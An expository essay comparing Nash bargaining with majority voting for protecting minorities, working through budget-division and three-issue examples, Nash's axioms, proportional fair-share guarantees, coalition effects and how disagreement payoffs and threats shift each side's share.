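# Minorities and Threat Advantage under Nash Bargaining and Majority Voting

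## What do majority voting and Nash bargaining do with the same conflict?

Majority voting and bargaining are two ways for a group to settle on one outcome when its members want different things. Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half of the voters support it. A bargain requires every party to agree, and if anyone refuses, everyone is left with the no-deal outcome. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out the best-known theory of where such a bargain would end. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the no-deal outcome. Economists use it to analyse negotiations, some philosophers use it to model a social contract, and AI researchers have tried using it to combine the preferences of groups that disagree.

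Nash bargaining can appeal to a small group because the formula multiplies the parties' gains, and the product is zero if any party gains nothing. It therefore never leaves a party without any gain if some other outcome would give every party a gain, whereas a majority vote easily can. But the formula measures each party's gain against what it would get without a deal, so a party that would do well without one can hold out for more. A party's threat advantage is the larger share it gets because failing to reach a deal would hurt it less, or hurt the others more. The political philosopher John Rawls used the phrase in 1958, when he rejected bargaining solutions as a basis for the social contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*.

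### Two conflicts and how a majority decides them

Suppose 70 people want a budget of 100 spent on project A and 30 want it spent on project B, and each person cares only about how much money their preferred project gets. If the group votes, the 70 pass a proposal to spend everything on A, and any amendment that moves money to B loses by 70 votes to 30. The whole budget would still go to A if the sides numbered 51 and 49, or if the 30 desperately needed B, because a ballot records which side voters are on, not how much they care.

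Now let the same 70 and 30 people decide three separate issues, on each of which the two groups take opposite sides. Losing an issue is worth 0 to everyone. Winning is worth more on some issues than on others:

| Issue | Value of winning to each majority member | Value of winning to each minority member | Winner under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | Majority |
| Second | 4 | 1 | Majority |
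| Third | 1 | 8 | Majority |

Each majority member ends with 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and each minority member with 0.

In the division example, every unit of money that goes to B is a unit that A loses. But in the three-issue example, the majority could concede the third issue and keep 9 of its 10, while the minority would go from 0 to 8. Separate majority votes on the three issues never produce that trade, because on each issue 70 people have some reason to vote one way and only 30 the other.

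The 30 are a persistent minority. They lose most votes because the same people keep forming the majority. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, study a remedy that keeps voting. Each voter receives a stock of votes to cast over a series of decisions, so a minority can save its votes for the issue it cares about most. It then wins only where its own preference is strong and the majority's is weak, as on the third issue. Bargaining instead requires the minority's consent to any deal.

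### Utility and the no-deal outcome

Nash's model starts from utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. The numbers reflect choices between gambles. If a minority member values the third issue at 8 and the first at 1, she finds a certain win on the first as good as a one-in-eight chance of winning the third. The scale and zero point are arbitrary. As Nash pointed out, if a function u describes a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, so multiplying all her numbers by ten would leave her preferences unchanged. Her 8 on the third issue therefore cannot show that she cares more about it than a majority member, with his 5, cares about the first. Both columns in the table add up to 10 to make the arithmetic easy, and the totals don't show whether either member cares more.

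The disagreement point consists of the payoffs the parties receive if they reach no deal, and each party's own payoff there is its disagreement payoff. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. Kıbrıs points out that a deal needs everybody's agreement, but any single party can bring about the disagreement point by saying no. A deal must therefore satisfy individual rationality, which means that no party ends up worse off than at the disagreement point, because a party that would be worse off would refuse the deal.

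For the two examples above, the simplest assumption is that without a deal the budget stays unspent and the three issues stay undecided, which is worth 0 to everyone. Other assumptions are possible, and the results depend heavily on the choice.

If the parties measure their payoffs in a common unit such as money, the surplus is what a deal yields beyond the sum of their disagreement payoffs. Two firms that would earn 20 and 30 apart and 90 together have a surplus of 40 to divide. An outside option, unlike a disagreement payoff, is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation for good. For a worker on strike, the disagreement payoff may be strike pay during the talks, and the outside option may be a job with another employer.

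### The Nash product and the four axioms

For two parties with payoffs x₁ and x₂ and disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, the Nash product is

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

and the solution is the feasible outcome, with neither gain below zero, at which this product is largest. Each further party adds a factor. There is also a weighted version, which raises each party's gain to a power, the party's bargaining weight:

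(x₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^w₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

The choice of weights affects how much a minority gets. Let x be the amount spent on A in the division example. If the two camps count as two equal parties, the product is x × (100 − x). If all 100 people count as separate parties, the product has 70 factors of x and 30 factors of 100 − x, and it peaks at the same division as the weighted product with exponents 0.7 and 0.3. Weighting each group by its share of the population is therefore equivalent to treating every person as a separate party, while the unweighted version gives a group of 30 the same weight as a group of 70. Both products are zero at 100 to 0, so maximizing either one leaves the 30 with part of the budget.

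Nash did not simply propose the product as a sensible compromise. He laid down general conditions that a solution should meet and proved that no other rule meets them. Kıbrıs lists them as four axioms, under the names now usual:

- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle on an outcome if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem is the same from every party's side, all parties get the same payoff.
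- Scale invariance: the choice of scale and zero point for a person's utility has no effect on the outcome.
- Contraction independence: if some outcomes drop out and the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

In the proof for two people, we choose each person's scale so that the outcome with the largest product lies at (1, 1) and the no-deal outcome at (0, 0). No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger set that is symmetric between the two people and has (1, 1) on its edge. Symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1) in the larger set, and contraction independence then requires the same choice in the original set. Without symmetry, the other three axioms also allow the weighted versions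 of the Nash solution. Contraction independence is controversial, and the dispute over it led to the rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which takes account of the best payoff each party could hope for.

Nash illustrated the result with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. At the solution, Bill gives up everything except the box, and Jack gives up everything except the hat. In the utilities Nash assigned, Bill trades goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, and Jack trades 4 for 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, and the product, 60, is the largest that any trade can produce. These gains don't show that Bill got the better of the trade, because the units are arbitrary. If Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, his gain would be 50, but the same trade would still have the largest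 product. The two sides make the same profit only when money serves both as a common measure.

### What Nash claimed in 1950

Nash used "solution" to mean the amount of satisfaction each person should expect to get from the opportunity to bargain. He assumed that both people are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully and have equal bargaining skill. He used the phrase "fair bargains" for agreements that two such people might reach. He explained the symmetry axiom, which looks most like a principle of fairness, as an expression of equal bargaining skill. His argument doesn't refer to need, desert or the equal moral standing of persons, so anyone who wants to recommend the solution as just needs a separate argument for that.

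The 1950 article also leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by a threat. Nash restricted it to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the worst Bill can do is keep his book. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. The restriction matters for group decisions because a majority that can act on its own vote can affect the minority without its consent. Applying the 1950 model to the 70 and the 30 therefore assumes that neither side can use the budget alone.

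### Negotiating a deal and calculating one

One of the two uses of the Nash solution is to describe real negotiations, in which the parties make offers, reject them and sometimes walk out. Kıbrıs attributes this use to Nash and adds that the test is how well the rule fits what negotiators do. In a RAND Corporation paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash also derived a solution in a second way, by modelling the steps of the negotiation as a game.

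Nash bargaining can also be used much as an arbitrator would use it. Someone estimates what each party values, calculates the result and recommends it, and the parties need never meet. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a grant-making body with three claimants: teachers who want art supplies, residents who want a block party and municipal workers who want to unionise. The body could call them together to talk, or it could compute the outcome with the largest Nash product, using each group's size as its exponent. The paper compares this second method with a simple sum of utilities in a study of how people and language models judge compromises.

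A calculated agreement seems to have less authority than a real one. The 30 consent to a deal if they sign it, but not if an arbitrator merely works out that they would have signed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this a well-known objection to hypothetical contracts. Contract theorists mostly answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the imagined agreement is meant to show what reasons people have for accepting an arrangement, not to bind them. That answer seems good, but it makes those reasons depend entirely on how the imagined bargain is described. If the starting point is arbitrary, the reasons are too.

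Even when a Nash bargain is only calculated, and no one makes threats or walks out, someone has to specify each party's disagreement payoff. Moore and colleagues set the disagreement point at a utility of one because, for technical reasons, their version of the Nash product does not work properly at lower values. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, faces the same problem with agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never communicate. Each agent tries to work out a compromise that the others would also choose. Treutlein finds it unclear what "no compromise" should mean for them. It might mean that all of them pursue their own goals, or it might mean the threat point, where each has chosen its no-deal action to improve its share of the eventual bargain. These agents cannot explicitly coerce each other, but Treutlein does not rule out threats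 altogether, since whatever makes an imaginary bargain relevant to them could make imaginary threats relevant too.

In the division example, an arbitrator who takes an unspent budget as the no-deal outcome has 100 to divide between the two camps. If the arbitrator instead takes the majority's own decision as the no-deal outcome, there is nothing to offer the 30, because any money moved to B would leave the 70 worse off than with no deal.

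### Small groups and weak groups

A minority is often the weaker party in an election, but it need not be in a bargain, where a group is weak if it would suffer badly without a deal or has little that the others would miss. Suppose the 30 are rich enough to build a version of B with their own money, while the 70 cannot build A without the common budget. Then the 30 can wait for a deal and the 70 cannot, even though the 30 are still the smaller group.

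Large groups can also be weak. Contractarian theories derive moral rules from a bargain among self-interested people, in which each party must be able to contribute to the joint product or at least disrupt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, critics object that this threatens to leave the severely disabled, animals and the global poor, who are a large group, entirely outside justice. Attitudes to risk also affect bargaining strength, regardless of a group's size. In one version of the accession talks, Kıbrıs gives both sides a disagreement payoff of 0 and makes the candidate country, which wants a high tariff, more averse to risk than the Union. The agreed tariff then falls from one half to one third of the maximum.

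The source of a party's strength also makes no difference to the formula's result. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point count as the same problem, however different they are in other respects. A fallback of a given value enters the product as the same number whether the 30 saved up for it over years or owe it to a threat to wreck project A.

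Nash bargaining requires consent, which helps a group that would lose every vote, but the terms of the deal favour whoever loses least by withholding it. Both effects help a minority that is small and strong. If the minority is small and weak, the need for its consent helps it but the terms favour the other side, and the question is which effect is larger.

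## When does Nash bargaining give a small group more than majority voting?

To isolate how the need for consent affects a small group, suppose that everyone's payoff from failing to agree is 0. No party then has a threat advantage, and any difference between the two groups' payoffs comes from their numbers or from what they want. Unequal disagreement payoffs would shift all the results in favor of whoever has the higher one.

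### Dividing the budget and trading the issues

In the division example, let p be the fraction of the budget that goes to project A. If each of the 100 people is a party, the Nash product is proportional to

p^70 × (1 − p)^30

The Nash product is largest where its logarithm, 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives 70/p = 30/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. Project A gets 70 per cent of the budget and project B gets 30 per cent, whereas a majority vote would give B nothing. Camps of 51 and 49 would split the budget 51 to 49, and a single dissenter among 100 people would direct 1 per cent of it.

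As Moore and colleagues point out, maximising the product of payoffs is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time a payoff doubles, so raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 50 to 100. Suppose the split is 90 for A and 10 for B. Moving one unit to B would lower the payoff of each of the 70 by about 1 per cent but raise the payoff of each of the 30 by 10 per cent, so the product would rise. At 70 for A and 30 for B, the two effects cancel. The logarithm also falls without limit as a payoff approaches zero, so no gain to the others can make up for leaving someone with nothing.

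In the three-issue example, the minority can do much better than its share of the population:

| Issues the majority wins | Majority member's payoff | Minority member's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| First only | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The other four combinations have products of 36 or less, and no lottery between the combinations has a higher product. The table treats each group as one party, but counting all 100 people separately leads to the same choice. The minority therefore wins the third issue.

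This result depends on settling the three issues together. If the group bargained over each one separately and split it by lottery, the majority would win each with a probability of 0.7. The expected payoffs would be 7 for the majority and 3 for the minority, worse for both than 9 and 8. Combining the issues would not change the outcome under majority voting, because the 70 would still vote for the package in which they win everything.

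The minority's gain also depends on the two groups caring about different issues. Suppose the minority instead valued the first issue at 8 and the third at only 1, while the majority still valued the first at 5. If every person counts as a party, the Nash solution would then be a lottery. The majority would always win the second and third issues, and the minority would win the first with probability 0.6, giving expected payoffs of 7 for the majority and 4.8 for the minority. The minority would still do better than under majority rule, but the groups would have less to trade.

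In the original three-issue example, the minority is certain to win the third issue if it makes up at least a tenth of the group. Below that, its chance of winning shrinks with its size. In a group of 100, a minority of 5 would win the issue half the time, for an expected payoff of 4, and a lone dissenter would win it one time in ten.

A small group can sometimes get more from majority voting. Suppose there are camps of 45, 45 and 10 voters, each with its own project. Neither large camp has a majority, so the 10 can offer their votes to whichever promises them more. They may get far more than the 10 units they would get under Nash bargaining, or nothing if the two large camps vote together. Nash bargaining reliably gives a small group more when it faces a united majority, but the group may prefer a vote when it can decide which of two large camps wins.

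### Decisions that cannot be divided

Suppose the group has only one yes-or-no decision to make. One camp gets everything and the other gets nothing, so the Nash product is zero for both answers and can't be used to choose between them. Bargaining can help only if the group has some way to reach an outcome in between.

Nash's model includes lotteries for this reason. With every person as a party, the best lottery gives the majority's answer a 70 per cent chance and the minority's a 30 per cent chance. Random dictatorship, in which everyone has an equal chance of being picked to decide alone, gives the same odds. If the group decides something similar every week, the 30 will get their way about three weeks in ten. But if it is deciding once whether to flood a valley, the 30 will most likely lose everything, and it is doubtful whether having had a chance should comfort them much. Aziz, Bogomolnaia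 and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, concentrate on frequent decisions with low stakes, such as how a public television station should divide its broadcasting time between languages. They regard randomising as only second best in the traditional setting of rare votes with high stakes.

Side payments can make the lottery unnecessary. Suppose the 70 would together pay up to 60 for a yes, and the 30 would together pay up to 40 for a no. The 70 to 30 lottery gives the majority an expected value of 42 and the minority 12. If the majority can pay for consent, the group can instead choose yes for certain and divide the 60. When each person counts as a separate party to the bargain, each gets 0.6, so the majority keeps 42 and pays the minority 18. The minority gets more than under the lottery, and the majority gets the same. This only works if the majority can raise the money and the minority regards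 money as compensation, which it might not if the question is whether to ban its religious dress.

### A guarantee in proportion to size

The 70 to 30 split is one case of a more general guarantee. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) studies lotteries and time-shares when each person either likes or dislikes each outcome. A person's utility is the total share of the outcomes she likes. For example, if she likes outcomes that take up 40 per cent of the time, her utility is 0.4.

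In the same model, Aziz and colleagues discuss a property called group fair share. For any s people out of n, the outcomes that at least one of them likes must together receive at least s/n of the total. If all s people like exactly the same outcomes, each of them therefore gets a utility of at least s/n. In the division example, 70 people like A and 30 like B, so A must get at least 70 and B at least 30. Only a division of 70 to 30 meets both requirements.

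The proof that the Nash rule satisfies group fair share is short. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the payoffs at the Nash solution, which maximises the sum of their logarithms. Now shift a small fraction ε of the total toward some other mixture of outcomes, under which the payoffs would be V₁, …, Vₙ. Person i's logarithm changes by about ε(Vᵢ/Uᵢ − 1). Since the sum of the logarithms is already at its maximum, these changes cannot add up to more than zero, which means that

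V₁/U₁ + V₂/U₂ + … + Vₙ/Uₙ ≤ n

Take a group of s people, and let t be the total share of the outcomes that at least one of them likes. Let the other mixture drop the outcomes that no member likes and multiply the shares of the rest by 1/t. Each member's payoff then rises from Uᵢ to Uᵢ/t, so each member adds 1/t to the sum on the left, and the group adds s/t. Everyone else adds at least zero. Therefore s/t ≤ n, so t is at least s/n.

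The inequality also holds when people like outcomes to different degrees. If s people have identical utilities and nobody's payoff can fall below zero, it implies that they get at least s/n of their best possible payoff. In the three-issue example, this guarantees the minority at least 3 out of 10. The minority actually gets 8 because the majority gives up little by conceding the issue the minority cares about.

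Group fair share is weak if a group's members have different tastes, because it counts an outcome if even one of them likes it. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash rule also satisfies a stronger condition, core fair share. Suppose a group of s people out of n could control s/n of the total but would get nothing from the rest. Core fair share means that they could not use their part to make one member better off than under the rule without making another worse off. One of the paper's examples can be read as four club members choosing meeting days. One can come only on Monday, another on Monday or Tuesday, a third only on Tuesday and the fourth only on Friday. A schedule with 35 per cent of meetings on Monday, 35 per cent on Tuesday and 30 per cent on Friday fails core fair share, because the first three could take their three quarters of the meetings, divide them equally between Monday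 and Tuesday, and all attend more often. The Nash rule chooses this division, with 37.5 per cent of meetings on each of those days and 25 per cent on Friday.

In the division example, approval voting, which selects the outcome that most people like, leaves the camp of 30 with nothing. An egalitarian rule, which makes the lowest payoff as high as possible, splits the budget equally between the camps, even if one has 99 people and the other has one. The Nash rule lies between these two and gives every voter a reason to turn up, because each additional supporter of B increases B's share.

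Random dictatorship, with suitable rules for people who like several outcomes, also satisfies group fair share, so proportional protection alone is not a reason to prefer Nash bargaining. Unlike random dictatorship, the Nash rule is also efficient, meaning that no other mixture would help somebody without hurting somebody else. But it gives up random dictatorship's protection against lying, and a voter can sometimes gain by pretending to like an outcome she dislikes. Aziz and colleagues construct an example with 860 people, and a computer found another with 36. They credit Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong with proving that no rule can be efficient, make honesty everyone's best policy and guarantee each person 1/n.

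Protecting minorities also lowers total utility. In the division example, the 70 to 30 split produces about 83 per cent of the total utility the group would have if A received everything. Aziz and colleagues ran simulations with 3 to 20 people, 3 to 20 outcomes and random preferences. The Nash rule reached between 88 and 98 per cent of the highest possible total on average, and about 70 per cent in the worst case. Those averages are probably too high for a society with two hostile camps, because people with random preferences often have something in common.

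### People or blocs as parties

All of these guarantees assume that each person bargains as a separate party. If the two camps bargain as two equal parties instead, they split the budget 50-50, even if one camp has one member and the other has 99. The result in the three-issue example is still 9 and 8. The choice of parties therefore matters most when interests are directly opposed and there is little to trade.

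Counting people and counting blocs are mathematically related. Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten (1972) with proposing the weighted Nash solutions, and *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) shows that we can get them from the symmetric solution by making copies of the two people. If we replace one person with 70 copies and the other with 30, and give all copies of a person the same payoff, the symmetric solution for the 100 copies is the weighted solution for the original two, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A side's larger weight can therefore reflect its larger number of people rather than greater negotiating skill. But the theorem takes the number of copies as given, so it can't be used to decide whether to count people or blocs.

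The economist John Harsanyi noticed that people can lose by forming a bloc when the bloc counts as one party. Suppose three people must agree on how to divide a sum of money, and all of them get nothing if anyone refuses. By symmetry, each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one party, that party gets half and the outsider gets the other half. Each member of the pair then gets a quarter of the sum. Compared with bargaining separately, each of them loses a twelfth of the sum, and the outsider gains a sixth.

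In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues developed a version of the Nash solution for bargaining between coalitions, and it has the same consequence. When p groups divide a fixed sum under this solution, each member of a group of c people gets 1/(p × c) of the sum. In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) show that five other solutions from the literature on coalitions give the same answer in bargaining problems of this kind.

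The result applies to pure bargaining problems, in which no deal is possible unless everybody agrees. In Harsanyi's example, each of the three people already has a veto, and two of them exchange their separate vetoes for a joint one. An employer, however, can often reach a deal with some workers and do without the rest. Workers can gain bargaining power by forming a union because it takes that possibility away. Chae and Heidhues likewise find that forming a coalition can benefit its members when the situation is not one of pure bargaining. Majority voting is not pure bargaining either, since a single voter has no veto to lose and wins by joining with others.

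Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, takes up Chae and Heidhues's explanation of why merging can lower payoffs: people who merge give up their separate rights to talk. Vidal-Puga models this as the right to make a proposal. In an earlier version of his model, each coalition agreed on a proposal, and one was chosen at random, with equal chances, for the other coalitions to consider. In the new version, a coalition's chance is proportional to its size. In one three-person example, merging reduced each partner's payoff from about 1.14 to 1.13 under the earlier procedure, but raises it to about 1.17 under the new one.

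A more basic objection is that people who cooperate don't have to appoint a single negotiator. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, gives an example with one risk-neutral person and two risk-averse people. If everyone bargains separately, the two risk-averse people each get a quarter of the money, or half in total. If one negotiator represents them both, they get a third in total. Imai argues that members of a coalition who could sign any contract would not choose this arrangement, since they could agree to share their winnings and still bargain individually. In earlier work with Watanabe, he found that if everyone is risk-neutral, being free to form such coalitions doesn't change the division.

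This objection seems right about people who choose how to organise themselves, but it doesn't help a minority if someone else decides who the parties are. An arbitrator has to list the parties before computing a Nash solution, and if the arbitrator lists blocs, a member of a bloc cannot ask to be counted separately.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive from a set of axioms a family of solutions in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least 0. If α is 0, every group counts equally, and if α is 1, every person does. Values between 0 and 1 give intermediate rules. With α at one half, our two camps would split the budget about 60 to 40.

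Any α below 1 gives groups a reason to split. With α at one half, the 30 could divide into two groups of 15 and raise their combined share from about 40 to 48 per cent. With α at 0, they could raise it from a half to two thirds. The 70 could respond by splitting too, and if everyone split until each person was a separate party, the division would be back at 70 to 30. If α is above 1, groups gain by merging instead. α = 1 is the only value at which groups gain nothing by splitting or merging, which is a strong argument for weighting groups in proportion to their size when anyone can found a new one. That argument is weaker when the groups are fixed and their separate consent matters in its own right, as with the member states of a federation.

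Counting people does not end the dispute over boundaries, because a camp can still gain by enrolling new members. It also may not describe how groups bargain. Bates White's *Group Bargaining A Model of International Treaty Ratification* summarises a model in which a group's size does not affect the total it can expect from a negotiation, but a stricter requirement for ratifying the deal at home raises that total.

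### How much people care

The Nash solution depends on how much a person cares about each issue relative to the others, but not on whether she cares more than somebody else does. The minority gets the third issue partly because it values that issue at eight times each of the others. But multiplying all of a minority member's utilities by ten would not change the outcome, because the solution is scale invariant. Vote budgets have a similar limit if everyone receives the same number of votes.

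In the division example, there is only one thing to care about, so how strongly people feel makes no difference. The 30 get 30 units whether B is a clinic they need to stay alive or a fountain they would find pleasant. An advantage of scale invariance is that nobody can gain by claiming to feel everything ten times as strongly.

A utilitarian rule selects the outcome with the highest sum of everyone's utilities. It can reflect differences between people only if their utilities share a common scale. If we take the figures in the three-issue example at face value, conceding the third issue gives 70 × 9 + 30 × 8 = 870, against 700 if the majority wins everything, so the sum and the Nash product select the same outcome. They select different outcomes in the division example. If everyone values a unit of money for their project equally, the sum is highest when all the money goes to A. If each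 of the 30 cares three times as much as each of the 70, the sum is highest when all of it goes to B. A minority with an intense and provable need can therefore do better under the utilitarian rule than under Nash bargaining, but a minority with an ordinary preference may get nothing.

Moore and colleagues object to using the sum of the groups' gains because it can favour small groups with very strong opinions, a problem philosophers call fanaticism, and because it relies on comparisons between groups that are hard to justify. In one of their test cases, the sum and the product of the gains rank two health proposals differently even though the groups are equal in size. The first proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and by 101 dollars for each of two others. The second would cut it by 51 dollars for all three. The sum is higher for the first proposal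 (203 to 153), while the product is higher for the second (132,651 to 10,201).

The two rules are nevertheless closely related. Treutlein shows that people who cooperate must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. In the Nash solution, each person's weight is one divided by the payoff she ends up with, as the inequality in the proof above shows, so someone who would otherwise get little counts for more. If we multiply her utilities by ten, her payoff also grows tenfold and her weight shrinks to a tenth, so the scale of her utilities has no effect.

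An alternative to Nash bargaining is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale, for example by giving them all the same variance, and then add them up. Treutlein argues against this because the resulting compromise can leave some people worse off than no compromise would, which the Nash solution rules out. In the division example, adding standardised utilities would leave the 30 no worse off than an unspent budget, but it would give the whole budget to A, just as a majority vote does.

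## How does a better no-deal outcome become a larger share?

The 70 to 30 division assumed that both camps would get nothing without a deal. Suppose instead that if the talks fail, the group's rules give project A 40 of the 100 and the other 60 is lost. Both sides still want a deal to avoid losing the 60, but the majority now has less to lose if the talks fail. Under Nash bargaining, project A gets 82.

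### Splitting the surplus

Let two parties divide 100, with disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂ and bargaining weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. The surplus is 100 − d₁ − d₂. If g₁ and g₂ are the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs, the weighted Nash product is largest where

w₁ ln g₁ + w₂ ln g₂

is largest. Moving a little money from the second party to the first raises the first term at the rate w₁/g₁ and lowers the second at the rate w₂/g₂. At the maximum these rates are equal, so the gains are in proportion to the weights. Since the gains add up to the surplus, each party gets

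its disagreement payoff + its weight × the surplus

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the division example comes out as follows:

| No-deal payoffs (majority, minority) | Surplus | Majority's share | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 40, 0 | 60 | 82 | 18 |
| 0, 40 | 60 | 42 | 58 |
| 35, 15 | 50 | 70 | 30 |

Threat advantage can therefore favour either side. A minority with a fallback of 40 gets more than half the budget, although it has less than a third of the members. In the last row, both sides have fallbacks, but these are in the same ratio as the weights, so their effects cancel out.

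Under the formula, an extra unit of fallback reduces the surplus by one unit, but the party that holds the fallback bears only its own weighted share of that loss. The minority therefore gains 0.7 from each extra unit of its own fallback, while the majority gains only 0.3 from each unit of its own. A good fallback is more valuable to a party with a low bargaining weight, which helps small groups that have their own resources.

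### When a vote decides if the talks fail

Many groups vote when they cannot agree. If majority rule is the no-deal outcome, the disagreement payoffs in the division example are 100 and 0, the surplus is 0, and the minority gets nothing. In the three-issue example, the disagreement payoffs are 10 and 0. Conceding any issue would leave the majority with less than 10, so individual rationality rules out the trade that gave the minority 8, along with every other outcome except the one the majority would vote for.

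For a bargain to exist, the minority must offer something that the majority cannot get by voting, such as money. Suppose the figures in the three-issue example are the amounts of money each person would pay to win. Conceding the third issue costs the majority 70 in total and is worth 240 to the minority, so the surplus is 170. If each person bargains as a separate party, the surplus is divided equally and everyone gains 1.70. Each minority member pays 6.30 to win the issue, and each majority member ends with 11.70. If the no-deal outcome had been three undecided issues instead of a majority vote, everyone would have ended with 8.70, which is 7 more for each minority member.

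Money is less likely to help in the division example. Moving one unit from A to B hurts 70 people and benefits 30, so the minority can pay for the move only if each of its members values a unit more than 7/3 times as much as a majority member does. The minority might have other things to offer, such as skills needed for project A or votes on an issue that divides the majority.

Doubt about the result of the vote also makes a bargain possible. Suppose the minority has a one-in-ten chance of winning each of the three votes because enough majority members might stay at home. Voting is then worth 9 to a majority member and 1 to a minority member. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the Nash solution gives the minority the third issue with a probability of about 0.39 and the majority everything else. The payoffs are about 9.6 and 3.1, so both sides do better than they would by voting. A persistent minority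 has little of this leverage because everyone knows who will win.

### Threats that a party chooses

In Nash's 1953 article, each party first chooses an action and commits to carrying it out if the talks fail. The parties then bargain, with the payoffs from the two actions as the disagreement point. The commitment has to be binding because carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it, so the other side would otherwise have little reason to believe it.

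Suppose two parties with equal weights share 100 and would each get 20 without a deal. They split the money 50-50. The first party then finds a threat that would cost it 5 and the second party 20, so the no-deal payoffs become 15 and 0. The surplus rises to 85, and the first party gets 15 + 42.5 = 57.5, leaving 42.5 for the second. With equal weights, the first party's share is

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

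so only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters. It pays to harm the other side, even at a cost to oneself, whenever the other side would lose more.

If the second party can make the same kind of threat, it will, because each party gains 7.5 by making the threat, whatever the other does. When both make it, the no-deal payoffs fall to −5 each and the split returns to 50-50, but a breakdown would now leave each party 25 worse off than if neither had made the threat. This does no harm in Nash's model, because fully informed and rational parties always reach a deal. Real talks sometimes fail, so real threats do more harm than the model implies.

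Unequal weights change which threats are profitable. With weights of 0.7 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority, the majority gains from any threat that would hurt it less than 7/3 times as much as it would hurt the minority, so it could gain even from a threat that would hurt it twice as much. The minority gains only from threats that would hurt the majority more than 7/3 times as much as they would hurt the minority.

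Threats can still give a minority something to bargain with when majority rule is the no-deal outcome. Suppose the 30 could blockade project A, which would cut its value from 100 to 60 and cost the 30 the equivalent of 10. The disagreement payoffs are then 60 for the majority and −10 for the minority, which leaves a surplus of 50. Splitting that surplus 70 to 30, by headcount, produces a deal of 95 to 5. If the two camps counted as equal parties and split it evenly, the deal would be 85 to 15. These calculations don't show whether the minority is entitled to the money.

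### Being stuck and walking away

In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argue that economists often make the mistake of treating an outside option, such as a striking worker's chance of a job elsewhere, as a disagreement payoff in the Nash product.

Suppose two people with equal bargaining weights divide 100. Neither receives anything while the talks continue, but the first can leave for good and get 30 elsewhere. The split-the-difference rule treats the 30 as a disagreement payoff, so the first person gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65, and the second gets 35. Under the rival rule, deal-me-out, the first person gets 50, because the outside option matters only if it is better than the deal she would get without it. If the option were worth 60, she would get 80 under split-the-difference but only 60 under deal-me-out, just enough to keep her from leaving.

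The argument for deal-me-out is that a threat matters only if it is credible. If the other person offers her 50, they can ignore her threat to leave for 30, because she would lose 20 by carrying it out. A threat to leave for 60 is credible, but it gives the other person no reason to offer more than 60.

Split-the-difference is still correct when there is a small chance that some outside event will end the talks and leave the parties with their disagreement payoffs. Those payoffs must then be subtracted before taking the product, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed and Ray and Vohra (2024) note in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*. Nobody has to threaten to leave, so credibility does not matter.

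Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analyse a negotiation of this kind in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*. In each round, a randomly chosen member of the group proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the talks either continue or break down, with fixed probabilities. When everyone has to agree, each member can expect her disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the surplus, but majority voting leads to quite different results.

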